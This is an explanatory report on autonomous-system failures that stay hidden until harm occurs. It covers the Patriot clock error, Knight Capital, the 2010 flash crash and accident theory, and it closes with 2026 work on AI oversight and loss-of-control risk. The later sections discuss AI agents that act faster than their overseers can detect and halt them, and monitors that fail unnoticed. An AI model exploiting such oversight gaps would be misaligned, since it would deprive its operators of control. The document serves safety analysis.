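# Managing risks from autonomous systems whose failures appear only after harm occurs

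## How a failure can stay hidden in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without a person approving each step. Examples include trading programs, flight-control software, driverless cars and AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal). Like everything engineered, these systems contain faults. Most faults come to light in testing or in the first weeks of use, and engineers repair them. Others remain for months or years while the system seems to work, and people learn of them when somebody has died or lost a great deal of money. Accident researchers and reliability engineers have long studied how to find such faults sooner and limit the damage in the meantime, and people working in AI safety and law have taken up the question more recently.

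A missile battery used in the 1991 Gulf War is a convenient first example because it was fairly simple by present standards, its fault was an arithmetic error, and investigators could calculate the consequences in metres.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, part of the Army's Patriot mobile air-defence system, was guarding the Dhahran air base that day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, the attack also wounded 97 people, and the Army fired no Patriot missiles. The fullest account of why the battery did not fire is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

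When a Patriot's radar detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and ignores everything outside a "range gate", a region of airspace around the predicted point. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud and the battery can fire. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted that count to a real number using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The error grew the longer the system ran without a restart.

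| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These are GAO's figures. The last column is the clock error multiplied by about 2,000 metres a second, somewhat more than the speed GAO gives for a Scud. A Patriot loses its target once the gate has shifted by half, which takes about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100, so its error was five times what the system could tolerate. For over three days it had been unable to track a target while appearing to work.

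The designers had built the Patriot to shoot at Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to move on after a few hours in one place. It had no internal data recorder. Portable recorders existed, but American commanders left them off because they feared that the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift of the gate after eight hours. Nobody at the office calculated that, if the shift grew in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. Officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. They still wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could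 shift the gate, but did not specify how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Throughout this period, users could have reset the clock to zero by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

### Some terms, and two things that are not latent failures

The lossy conversion was a *latent failure*, a fault that is present in a system but has not yet caused visible harm. The Israeli recordings were a *warning sign*, an observable event that occurred before the harm and came from the same fault. In other cases, a warning sign may come only from the same pattern of behaviour. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act recognises it. *Intervention time* is the time from that recognition until the effects of the failure stop.

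At Dhahran, both quantities depend on whom we count as able to act. The crew could have restarted the computer but had no reason to, so for them the delay lasted more than 80 hours, from about the twentieth hour to the impact. The Project Office recognised the drift between 11 and 16 February, but its remedy took another ten to fifteen days to reach the battery, mostly because of wartime transport. A message telling crews to restart every few hours would have needed no transport.

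A *near miss* is an event in which a failure occurred but chance or a safeguard prevented serious harm. GAO describes no clear case for the Patriot, but a battery could have run for thirty hours without a Scud arriving before the crew shut it down to install one of the six software updates that the Army issued during the conflict. The clock would have returned to zero, and nobody would have recorded anything because no harm had occurred. Many near misses must go unrecorded in this way.

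A latent failure is one that nobody has noticed, unlike a risk that somebody has weighed and accepted or a fault that is quickly detected. The sociologist Charles Perrow describes an accepted risk in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission decided that existing nuclear plants, and those it would license over the next four years, need not add a backup emergency shutdown system, because the cost was prohibitive. The decision may have been wrong, but the commission knew about the danger. Engineers who design safety equipment routinely distinguish latent failures from quickly detected ones. Liu and Rausand, in *Proof testing of safety-instrumented systems*, separate dangerous failures that a device's self-diagnosis catches almost at once from those that remain hidden until someone runs a deliberate test.

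After 11 February, the Patriot's clock error did not fit neatly into either of these categories. Staff in Huntsville knew about the error, so it was no longer completely hidden. But nobody had worked out how large it was, so nobody can be said to have accepted the risk. People can easily mistake a partly recognised fault like this for one that is under control.

### Speed, distribution and opacity

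For a failure that does damage at a steady rate, the total harm is roughly

H ≈ r × (D + I)

where r is the rate of harm, D the detection delay and I the intervention time. Suppose that a fault makes a software agent corrupt a customer's file once in every 100,000 tasks, and that 1,000 copies of the agent each carry out 200 tasks a day. The copies then corrupt two files a day between them. If the operator needs 60 days to notice and 4 days to withdraw the agent, the damage comes to 2 × 64 = 128 files. Halving the time it takes to withdraw the agent saves 4 files, and halving the detection delay saves 60. The formula is crude. Where harm comes in one blow, as at Dhahran, D + I measures only how long people were exposed to it, and where the damage compounds, the formula gives too low a figure. It does show where effort pays.

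Speed mainly increases r, the harm done per minute. Faults in a fast system don't necessarily stay hidden longer, but each minute they go unnoticed does more harm. The fixed time people need to read an alert, understand it and find someone with the authority to stop the machine also starts to make up most of the total delay. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

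Distribution also multiplies r, because every copy carries the same fault. It can raise or lower D, depending on whether anyone pools the reports from different copies. In the example above, each copy corrupts a file about once in 500 days, so a customer running a single copy would see one odd event in that time and think little of it. Someone who pooled the reports from all 1,000 copies would have ten cases by the end of the first working week. The Patriot failure fits this pattern fairly well. The batteries with recorders were in Israel, the battery that had been running for 100 hours was in Saudi Arabia, and the office that dealt with both did not connect the two facts. In a system made of many different interacting parts, the fault may lie in the combination, and each part's own records may look fine.

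Opacity lengthens D directly. A system can be opaque because its machinery is complicated, but also because it is behaving well. Williams (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, recalls a problem from the 1970s and 1980s with adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting their own model of the plant they control. During a long calm spell, the incoming signal carried too little information to determine the model's coefficients, and they drifted until the controller broke into violent oscillation. The oscillation supplied the missing information, so the coefficients recovered and the system became stable again. An operator who checked the record before the burst would have seen a controller that appeared to be working well. Williams proposes rating any AI application on how much time passes before its errors do damage, how observable its workings are, how much attention people give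 it and how far its actions can be corrected. This amounts to estimating D and I before a failure occurs.

Failures in present-day AI are often hidden in more ordinary ways. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the most worrying failures look like normal work, spread across several components and people, build up over time, and weaken the habits that would have caught them. Users who have had many good answers check less, so their reliance grows faster than the evidence for it. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such failures are. The late discoveries about AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that expert operators can miss them too.

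### Reason: faults that wait for a trigger

If faults can wait, it matters who leaves them there. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, separated active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, and people at the controls usually commit them: pilots, train drivers, control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose consequences lie dormant until they combine with some local trigger. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance crews are the likeliest to produce them. (Reason means the human decision. The usage here takes in the fault that such a decision leaves behind in the machine.)

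Dhahran is almost purely a case of latent failure. The 24-bit arithmetic, the lack of a recorder and the vague warning all predated the Scud's launch. It is hard to find any active failure, because the crew did nothing its instructions prohibited.

Reason took his evidence from the nuclear industry, whose operators' institute had analysed 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them. Most of the rest lay in maintenance or in decisions by the organisation. The figures support the claim that front-line staff get too much of the blame, but they are little help in finding latent failures in advance, because the analysts started from events that had already occurred. Perrow makes the general point in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, that investigators find conditions A and B after an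 accident and blame them, but nobody inspects the plants that had both and no accident.

In his best-known image, from the later *Human error* (2000), Reason compares a system's layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident needs the holes in many slices to line up for a moment. A hole in one slice ordinarily has no visible effect, because the next slice stops whatever comes through. Operators of a well-defended system therefore see few signs that it is decaying. Reason had already remarked in the 1990 paper that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who control it.

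He acknowledged the weakness in this idea. If people could identify latent failures only after a particular accident in a particular system, the idea would have little practical use. It needs general indicators that people can check beforehand and that are associated with accidents. Reports of accidents and injuries are the least an organisation can collect, and for prevention they are "too little and too late".

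### Perrow, and the organisations that seem to escape

Perrow doubted that better indicators would be enough. He developed his theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which much of the reactor core melted. He argued that nothing people design, build and run is perfect, so every part will fail at some time. Designers add alarms and backups, but in a system with complex interactions, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer foresaw, get past the backups and confuse the operators. If the system is also *tightly coupled*, meaning that its steps follow one another without slack, delay or substitutes, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls such an accident "normal", though it may be very rare, because it is inherent in the system and neither training nor engineering can eliminate it. At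 Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the operators could have dealt with any one of the four alone.

He also describes the warnings that came before Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which used similar equipment, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling too early, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. Davis-Besse was running at 9 per cent of capacity and came to no harm. An engineer from the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with that equipment. The memo slowly reached the customer-service division, which was concerned about interrupting production, and stalled there. Babcock and Wilcox sent it out nineteen months after the engineer wrote it, when the accident at Three Mile Island had already happened.

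Competent people noticed, understood and wrote down this near miss, but nothing changed. A presidential commission blamed poor communication. Perrow disagreed, because plants were filing some 2,000 event reports a year with the regulator, warnings always outnumber accidents, and only hindsight shows which warnings deserved priority. He added that although tight coupling encourages accidents, loose coupling between organisations weakens the warnings that pass between them. If all the organisations were tightly coupled, he argued, they would receive more signals than they could handle. Anyone who proposes to make AI systems safer by collecting more alerts has to answer these objections.

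Perrow's theory covers fewer accidents than its fame suggests. He says that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not system accidents in his sense, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. The Dhahran failure would not qualify either, since it had a single fault that was understandable and repeatable, and one line of guidance would have dealt with it.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues replied to Perrow by studying organisations that would be expected to have disasters but had not, including American air traffic control and two nuclear aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organisations" shared certain habits. They expected errors and rehearsed for them, and in busy periods authority passed from the most senior people to those with the most expertise. When one controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues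 gathered silently behind the chair and pointed at danger spots. Reason quotes Weick's description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event", meaning that it takes constant adjustment and success draws no attention. This makes latent failures hard to notice, because people in the system cannot tell whether a day without accidents was safe or lucky.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow's chart placed nuclear weapons and aircraft in the high-risk corner, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash, while mining, which he rated as low-risk, kills many people. But air traffic control does not refute Perrow, because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers,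 and they keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can be corrected before it causes harm. Leveson and colleagues conclude that risk depends on a system's particular design, not its industry. This seems the most useful result of the dispute. Designers of other systems can also build in time to intervene, though with some loss of efficiency.

Bourrier (2011) notes that each of the two theories was meant for very few cases. Williams reports a way to reconcile them by considering how an organisation changes over time. An organisation can be highly reliable for years, but its good record encourages shortcuts and practice drifts away from procedure, so it is unprepared when a sudden demand comes.

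### Maas: normal accidents with AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, applies Perrow's argument to artificial intelligence. Many AI systems are opaque even to their builders, and many operate in networks or markets where they react to one another faster than people can follow. By Perrow's criteria, they should be at least as prone to normal accidents as nuclear plants. Maas expects errors to be hard to detect and, once detected, hard to stop in time, so a human supervising a fast system may offer little protection.

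Operators of older technologies learned from close calls, but Maas points out that it is unclear what a close call would look like in some AI applications, so there may be few warnings to learn from. He also extends Perrow's doubts about safeguards to AI. Leveson and colleagues note that Perrow gave many examples of safety devices that caused accidents. In an AI system, self-monitoring software or automatic tripwires add parts that can fail unnoticed, and they encourage people to trust the system and take more risks with it.

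Maas allows for exceptions, such as criminal sentencing, where an AI system only advises a slow human institution and officials have time to check its output for errors. But time helps only if officials use it, and many of them may still accept a biased score that looks plausible. Maas proposes reducing coupling or opacity where possible, limiting a system's speed and autonomy outside the conditions it was built for, not running the same architecture everywhere, and sharing incident reports. He calls these remedies largely speculative, and they rest more on analogy than on accident rates. The criticism by Leveson and colleagues also applies here, because "AI", like "manufacturing", covers many different designs.

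### How often to test a safeguard

Maas's worry about devices that fail quietly has an exact counterpart in reliability engineering. Some safeguards stand idle until someone needs them, such as a shutdown valve or a *monitor*, meaning a person, program or AI model that watches a system's behaviour and raises alerts. Suppose hidden failures occur in such a safeguard at a rate of λ per hour, and someone tests it every T hours and repairs it at once if it has failed. When λT is small, the chance of a failure within one interval is about λT. The failure is equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so the safeguard is then out of action for half the interval on average. Multiplying the chance of failure by this half gives the share of time the safeguard is out of action, about λT/2.

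In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand use a component with a failure rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test interval T of one year, or 8,760 hours. The component is out of action for about 0.9 per cent of the time (λT/2), or about 77 hours a year. Monthly tests cut this to about 6 hours. The same component would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one, so its owner could easily conclude that it never fails and that testing is a waste of money. Yearly tests of 25 such components should find a failure roughly every two years, which is another argument for pooling records.

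Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, note that the simple formula assumes that the test reproduces the conditions of a real demand, that it reveals every hidden failure, and that the repair leaves the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add a term, Q₀, for defects that were there from the start and that the test never examines. The share of time the device is out of action becomes Q₀ + (1 − Q₀) × λT/2. If one device in fifty has such a defect, Q₀ is 0.02, and the total with yearly tests is 2.9 per cent. Monthly tests reduce it only to 2.1 per cent, and no testing schedule can bring it below 2 per cent.

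The Patriot's clock belonged in Q₀. In a one-hour bench test, the clock error would have shifted the range gate by 7 metres, a twentieth of what the system could tolerate, so the battery would have passed however often the test was repeated. Only a test that ran for about 20 hours without a restart would have exposed the fault. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems.

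## Fast failures in automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

The Patriot's clock took most of a day to drift far enough to matter, but a trading program can repeat a mistake more than a thousand times a second. A latent failure can therefore ruin a firm before its staff work out which machine is at fault. This happened to Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, when the broker accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares.

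### Knight Capital's old code

The fullest account of the Knight Capital failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a fast automatic router called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's system passed SMARS a customer's order, known as the parent, and SMARS sent out one or more smaller "child" orders to fill it. An old SMARS feature, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have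 kept sending child orders even after the parent was filled, but nothing activated it for seven years.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote code to replace Power Peg that reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

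On 1 August, SMARS began receiving customers' pre-market orders. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. The emails came from the same fault that later caused the loss, and the first left 89 minutes to act. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they came in. The SEC thinks a procedure for handling them could have prevented the loss. That is plausible, but the wording would have helped only a reader who knew that Power Peg should no longer have been there at all. Other readers might have been reassured that an obsolete feature was disabled.

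When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it had no way to relay this to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million per customer order.

Senior staff saw almost at once that a large position was building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account collected such trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the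 fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, but Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders now activated it there as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short (sold without owning them) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

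Detection delay was short at Knight, if we count from the opening bell and accept that seeing the position was enough to recognise a failure. Nearly all of the 45 minutes was intervention time, when staff knew they had a problem but kept the system running while they looked for its cause. In the earlier example of software agents that corrupt files, slow detection caused most of the damage.

Knight had seen an earlier sign of the same weakness in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data on Monday morning to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders unchecked. The SEC criticised these repairs as too narrow because they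 were designed only to stop the exact problem from recurring.

### The value of stopping early

Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had grown evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved about $409 million.

The assumption that Knight lost cash at a steady rate is rough, because the firm built up positions and its loss depended on what it cost to get out of them. Each sale tends to push the price down a little, so a large position costs more per share to sell than a small one. If the cost per share rises in proportion to the size of the position, and the position grows at a constant rate, the total loss grows with the square of the time.

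| Halt after (minutes) | Loss if it grows evenly ($ million) | Loss if it grows with the square of time ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 51.1 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 153.3 | 51.1 |
| 45 | 460 | 460 |

The failed repair spread the fault to more servers, which also suggests that the later minutes were worse. But Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened, so trading may have been unusually heavy in the first minutes. Either way, a halt in the first few minutes would probably have limited the loss to one the firm could absorb, rather than one that threatened its survival.

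### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight Capital's failure in 2012 came from a defect in its own program, but every program involved in the 2010 flash crash may have been working as its owner intended.

Shortly after 2:40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes, with no news to explain it, then recovered most of the loss in about a quarter of an hour. Some shares traded at absurd prices. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

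Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) jointly wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They released their main findings that September. The report centres on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

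At 2:32, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, were among the first buyers. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis in Chicago and sold equivalent shares or funds in New York, which spread the selling pressure there.

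The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts to one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds to 2:45:27, about 49 per cent of total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading added to the volume, and the fund's program sold in proportion to volume. If 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, a program with a 9 per cent target sells 4,500. If traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, although no new buyer has appeared. Meanwhile, standing orders to buy E-minis shrank from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

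Kirilenko and colleagues used records that linked every E-mini trade to an account. They identified the 16 busiest accounts that traded all day without building up large positions, and compared their trading during the crash with the three days before it. The relation between these accounts' holdings and price changes stayed the same as the market fell. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further. High-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse, but the result suggests that programs behaving as usual can do harm in an unusual market. In that case, none of their owners would have found a fault by inspecting their own program.

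The main academic disagreement is over why the selling met so few buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, suggest that arbitrage between markets broke down. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally buy from a large seller in one market and quickly resell in others, which indirectly connects the seller to buyers there. When arbitrageurs withdraw, only local buyers are left. On this view the mutual fund was partly a victim. The business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge reports that the fund sold most of its 75,000 contracts in the minutes after the breakdown. The official figures fit this fairly well, since they show that the fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, when the fall ended. But the CFTC and SEC staff blamed a thin market and a program that ignored price, as well as the size of the order.

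*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) lends some support to the official view. Kyle and Obizhaeva compared the price falls in five crashes with the predictions of a general model of trading costs. The temporary fall in 2010 was larger than predicted, which they take as a sign that selling fast makes the damage worse.

Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation points to a warning sign that an exchange could watch for, since price gaps between linked markets widened before prices collapsed. The evidence is only suggestive, though, and comes from a single crash. Any warning would also have come minutes ahead at most, leaving little time to discuss a response.

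Aldrich and colleagues examined all orders, not just completed trades, to the millisecond, and found the official explanation consistent with the data. They were more doubtful of the US government's later charge that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. His orders were far from the market price, and such orders had almost no effect on later prices. The researchers also found that reports of trades in a large New York index fund reached the market later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the CME's five-second pause, so the pause, the labels or both may have helped. Aldrich and colleagues call the finding preliminary, but it makes the best-known success of an automatic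 trading pause less certain.

### Safeguards that need no diagnosis

Researchers were still arguing about the cause of the flash crash six years later, and Knight's staff had only minutes to work out what was going wrong. In such cases, a safeguard is useful if it can act on a symptom, such as too many orders or an extreme price, before anyone understands the cause.

A *pre-trade limit* is the last check before an order leaves the firm. Software compares the order's price with the best price in the market and its size with a set maximum, looks for duplicates of recent orders, and adds the order's value to the firm's existing exposure. If any figure is over its limit, the software rejects the order. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring such controls. Knight's managers believed the firm complied, but the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

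Most of Knight's checks came before SMARS in the chain. The 212 parent orders were genuine and passed these checks, and SMARS then created the faulty child orders. A price check on child orders rejected only those more than 9.5 per cent away from the market price, and it did not cover orders meant for the opening auction, as all 212 parent orders were. The SEC suggests a simple comparison between the orders entering SMARS and those leaving it. Even a limit of ten times the number of shares in the parent order would have been exceeded early on. Knight had not considered a malfunction in SMARS in its compliance review. It had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal that one was missing.

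Pre-trade limits sometimes reject large orders that customers intended, and staff who often have to override the limits may stop taking them seriously. The limits also cannot detect that an order is harmful if the firm intends to place it. The mutual fund meant to sell 75,000 contracts in 2010, so a check for mistaken orders would not have flagged the sale. A minimum price in the fund's own selling program might have helped.

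An *automatic shut-off* tracks totals, such as the firm's position or its losses that day, and disconnects the whole program when a total crosses a threshold. Knight used such shut-offs for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It had also set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's final positions add up to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. If they had built up evenly in that account, a working limit would have tripped within the first second.

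A limit that tight might also trip on ordinary days, and a false halt would delay customers' orders and might leave the firm holding shares it was about to sell. Suppose that a false halt costs Knight $1 million and each further minute of a real failure costs $10.2 million. If p is the probability that the failure is real, stopping at once is better than spending another minute on diagnosis when 10.2p > 1 − p, which means p is above about 9 per cent. Knight's staff would therefore have been right to stop even if they thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that the failure was real. If a real failure cost only $100,000 a minute, it would make sense to investigate first unless p was above about 91 per cent.

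Shut-offs also depend on current data, but Knight's position monitor lagged under the conditions in which a shut-off would have needed it.

Exchanges impose *trading pauses*, or circuit breakers. The CME's version guards against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level (or to buy once it rises to one). One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a cascade would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half a per cent at the time, the exchange suspends trades for five seconds, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. It then sets a new price by auction and resumes normal trading. The pause gives programs time to reset and buyers time to place orders, though it is too short for a committee to act.

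A trading pause protects only the market that pauses. While the E-mini was recovering after 2:45, many individual shares and funds were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were executed at prices 60 per cent or more away from their level at 2:40. There is no good evidence that the pause in Chicago caused this, but a pause can in principle harm other markets, because sellers may move to them and arbitrageurs cannot link two markets when one is shut. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, uncoordinated pauses could repeat the breakdown in arbitrage between markets that they describe.

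*Price bands* block trades in a share outside a set range around its recent price, and trading usually pauses if the price stays at the edge of that range. Two weeks after the flash crash, while investigators were still looking for the cause, SEC chair Mary Schapiro (2010) told the Senate that the agency had worked with the exchanges on a limit to how far a single share's price could move before trading in it paused.

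A price band would have blocked the sale of Accenture shares at one cent, whatever the cause. It would have been less effective against Knight's orders. A 10 per cent band could have interrupted trading in the 37 stocks that Knight moved most, but many of Knight's trades were at prices well inside that range. Bands can also delay trading when a company's share price should fall because of real bad news.

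### From trading to AI systems

Two works from 2026 apply these ideas to AI. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure does harm:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here P(F) is the probability of a failure, and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure turns into harm at that level, and E[S | H] is the average size of the harm if it occurs. Better testing lowers P(F), and better oversight lowers P(H | F, A). Under some simplifying assumptions, P(H | F, A) equals the probability that the system carries out a faulty decision before anyone stops it. Engineers can influence this probability directly through the speed of detection, the means of overriding the system and the time a shut-off takes.

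In their worked example, a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI fails in 3 per cent of cases, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85 per cent of failures get through and the expected loss is $1.275 million a month. With review, 15 per cent get through and the loss is $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 better off. These inputs are assumptions, and the assumption that reviewers catch 85 per cent of failures is generous. But with the other figures unchanged, review pays for itself if it stops more than about 22 per cent of failures.

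Srivastava and Sah's treatment of Knight is less convincing. They use an earlier loss figure of $440 million, assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 probability of harm, and infer that each software deployment had a 98 per cent chance of failing. One disaster cannot support that estimate, which treats the loss that occurred as the average loss. They then assume that stronger oversight, including a halt within five minutes, would have lowered the probability of harm to 0.15 and so cut the expected loss to $74 million. But a five-minute halt at Knight would have come after thousands of bad trades, so it would have reduced the size of the harm and hardly changed the probability of some harm. Their figures for better testing give an even lower expected loss, $45 million, although they argue that organisations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight. They leave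 empirical tests to future work, and acknowledge that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight, in which case the probabilities of failure and of harm are not independent.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose own engineers use AI coding agents. Without assigning probabilities, they list the losses the company could not accept and the conditions that could lead to them, then turn each condition into a requirement. One condition is that the AI works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.

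For any action that matters to safety, the company must be able to detect a problem and intervene in less time than the system needs to act. If oversight falls behind, the company must notice and either slow the system down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the system, review everything it did while oversight was inadequate, repair the damage, and change the design before restarting.

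Carlucci and colleagues cite a publicly reported delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an AI agent's session and a human review. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. Under the rule, the company would have to hold all 180 or slow the agent to about one action every half-hour. A software change can wait that long before it goes into use, but an order to trade at the current price is worthless half an hour later. Restricting the rule to actions that matter to safety makes it workable, but somebody has to decide which actions those are. Knight made a similar choice when it designed its "Power Peg disabled" emails as routine messages.

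The analysis also lists ways in which an intervention can go wrong. A correction can add to the damage, as Knight's did. A shut-off can interrupt a task partway through, for example after an agent has deleted old files but before it has written the new ones. False halts can make staff less willing to order or obey later ones. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 such scenarios, then condensed them to about 30. They do not rank the scenarios or show that any has occurred at an AI company, so the list is most useful as a set of questions for a company to ask its own engineers.

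Their most concrete finding is that AI developers' public safety documents name a role that can approve wider use of a model before a full audit is complete, but none that can pause or restrict its use. A company may have assigned that power internally without publishing it. Knight, however, had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

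## A hidden design fault in the Boeing 737 MAX and the decision to keep flying

Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners and can ground them, had the authority that Knight's technicians lacked. On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Within nine days the FAA had decided that part of the aircraft's flight software needed a redesign, but it let the fleet keep flying in the meantime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software pushed its nose down, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

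### What MCAS did

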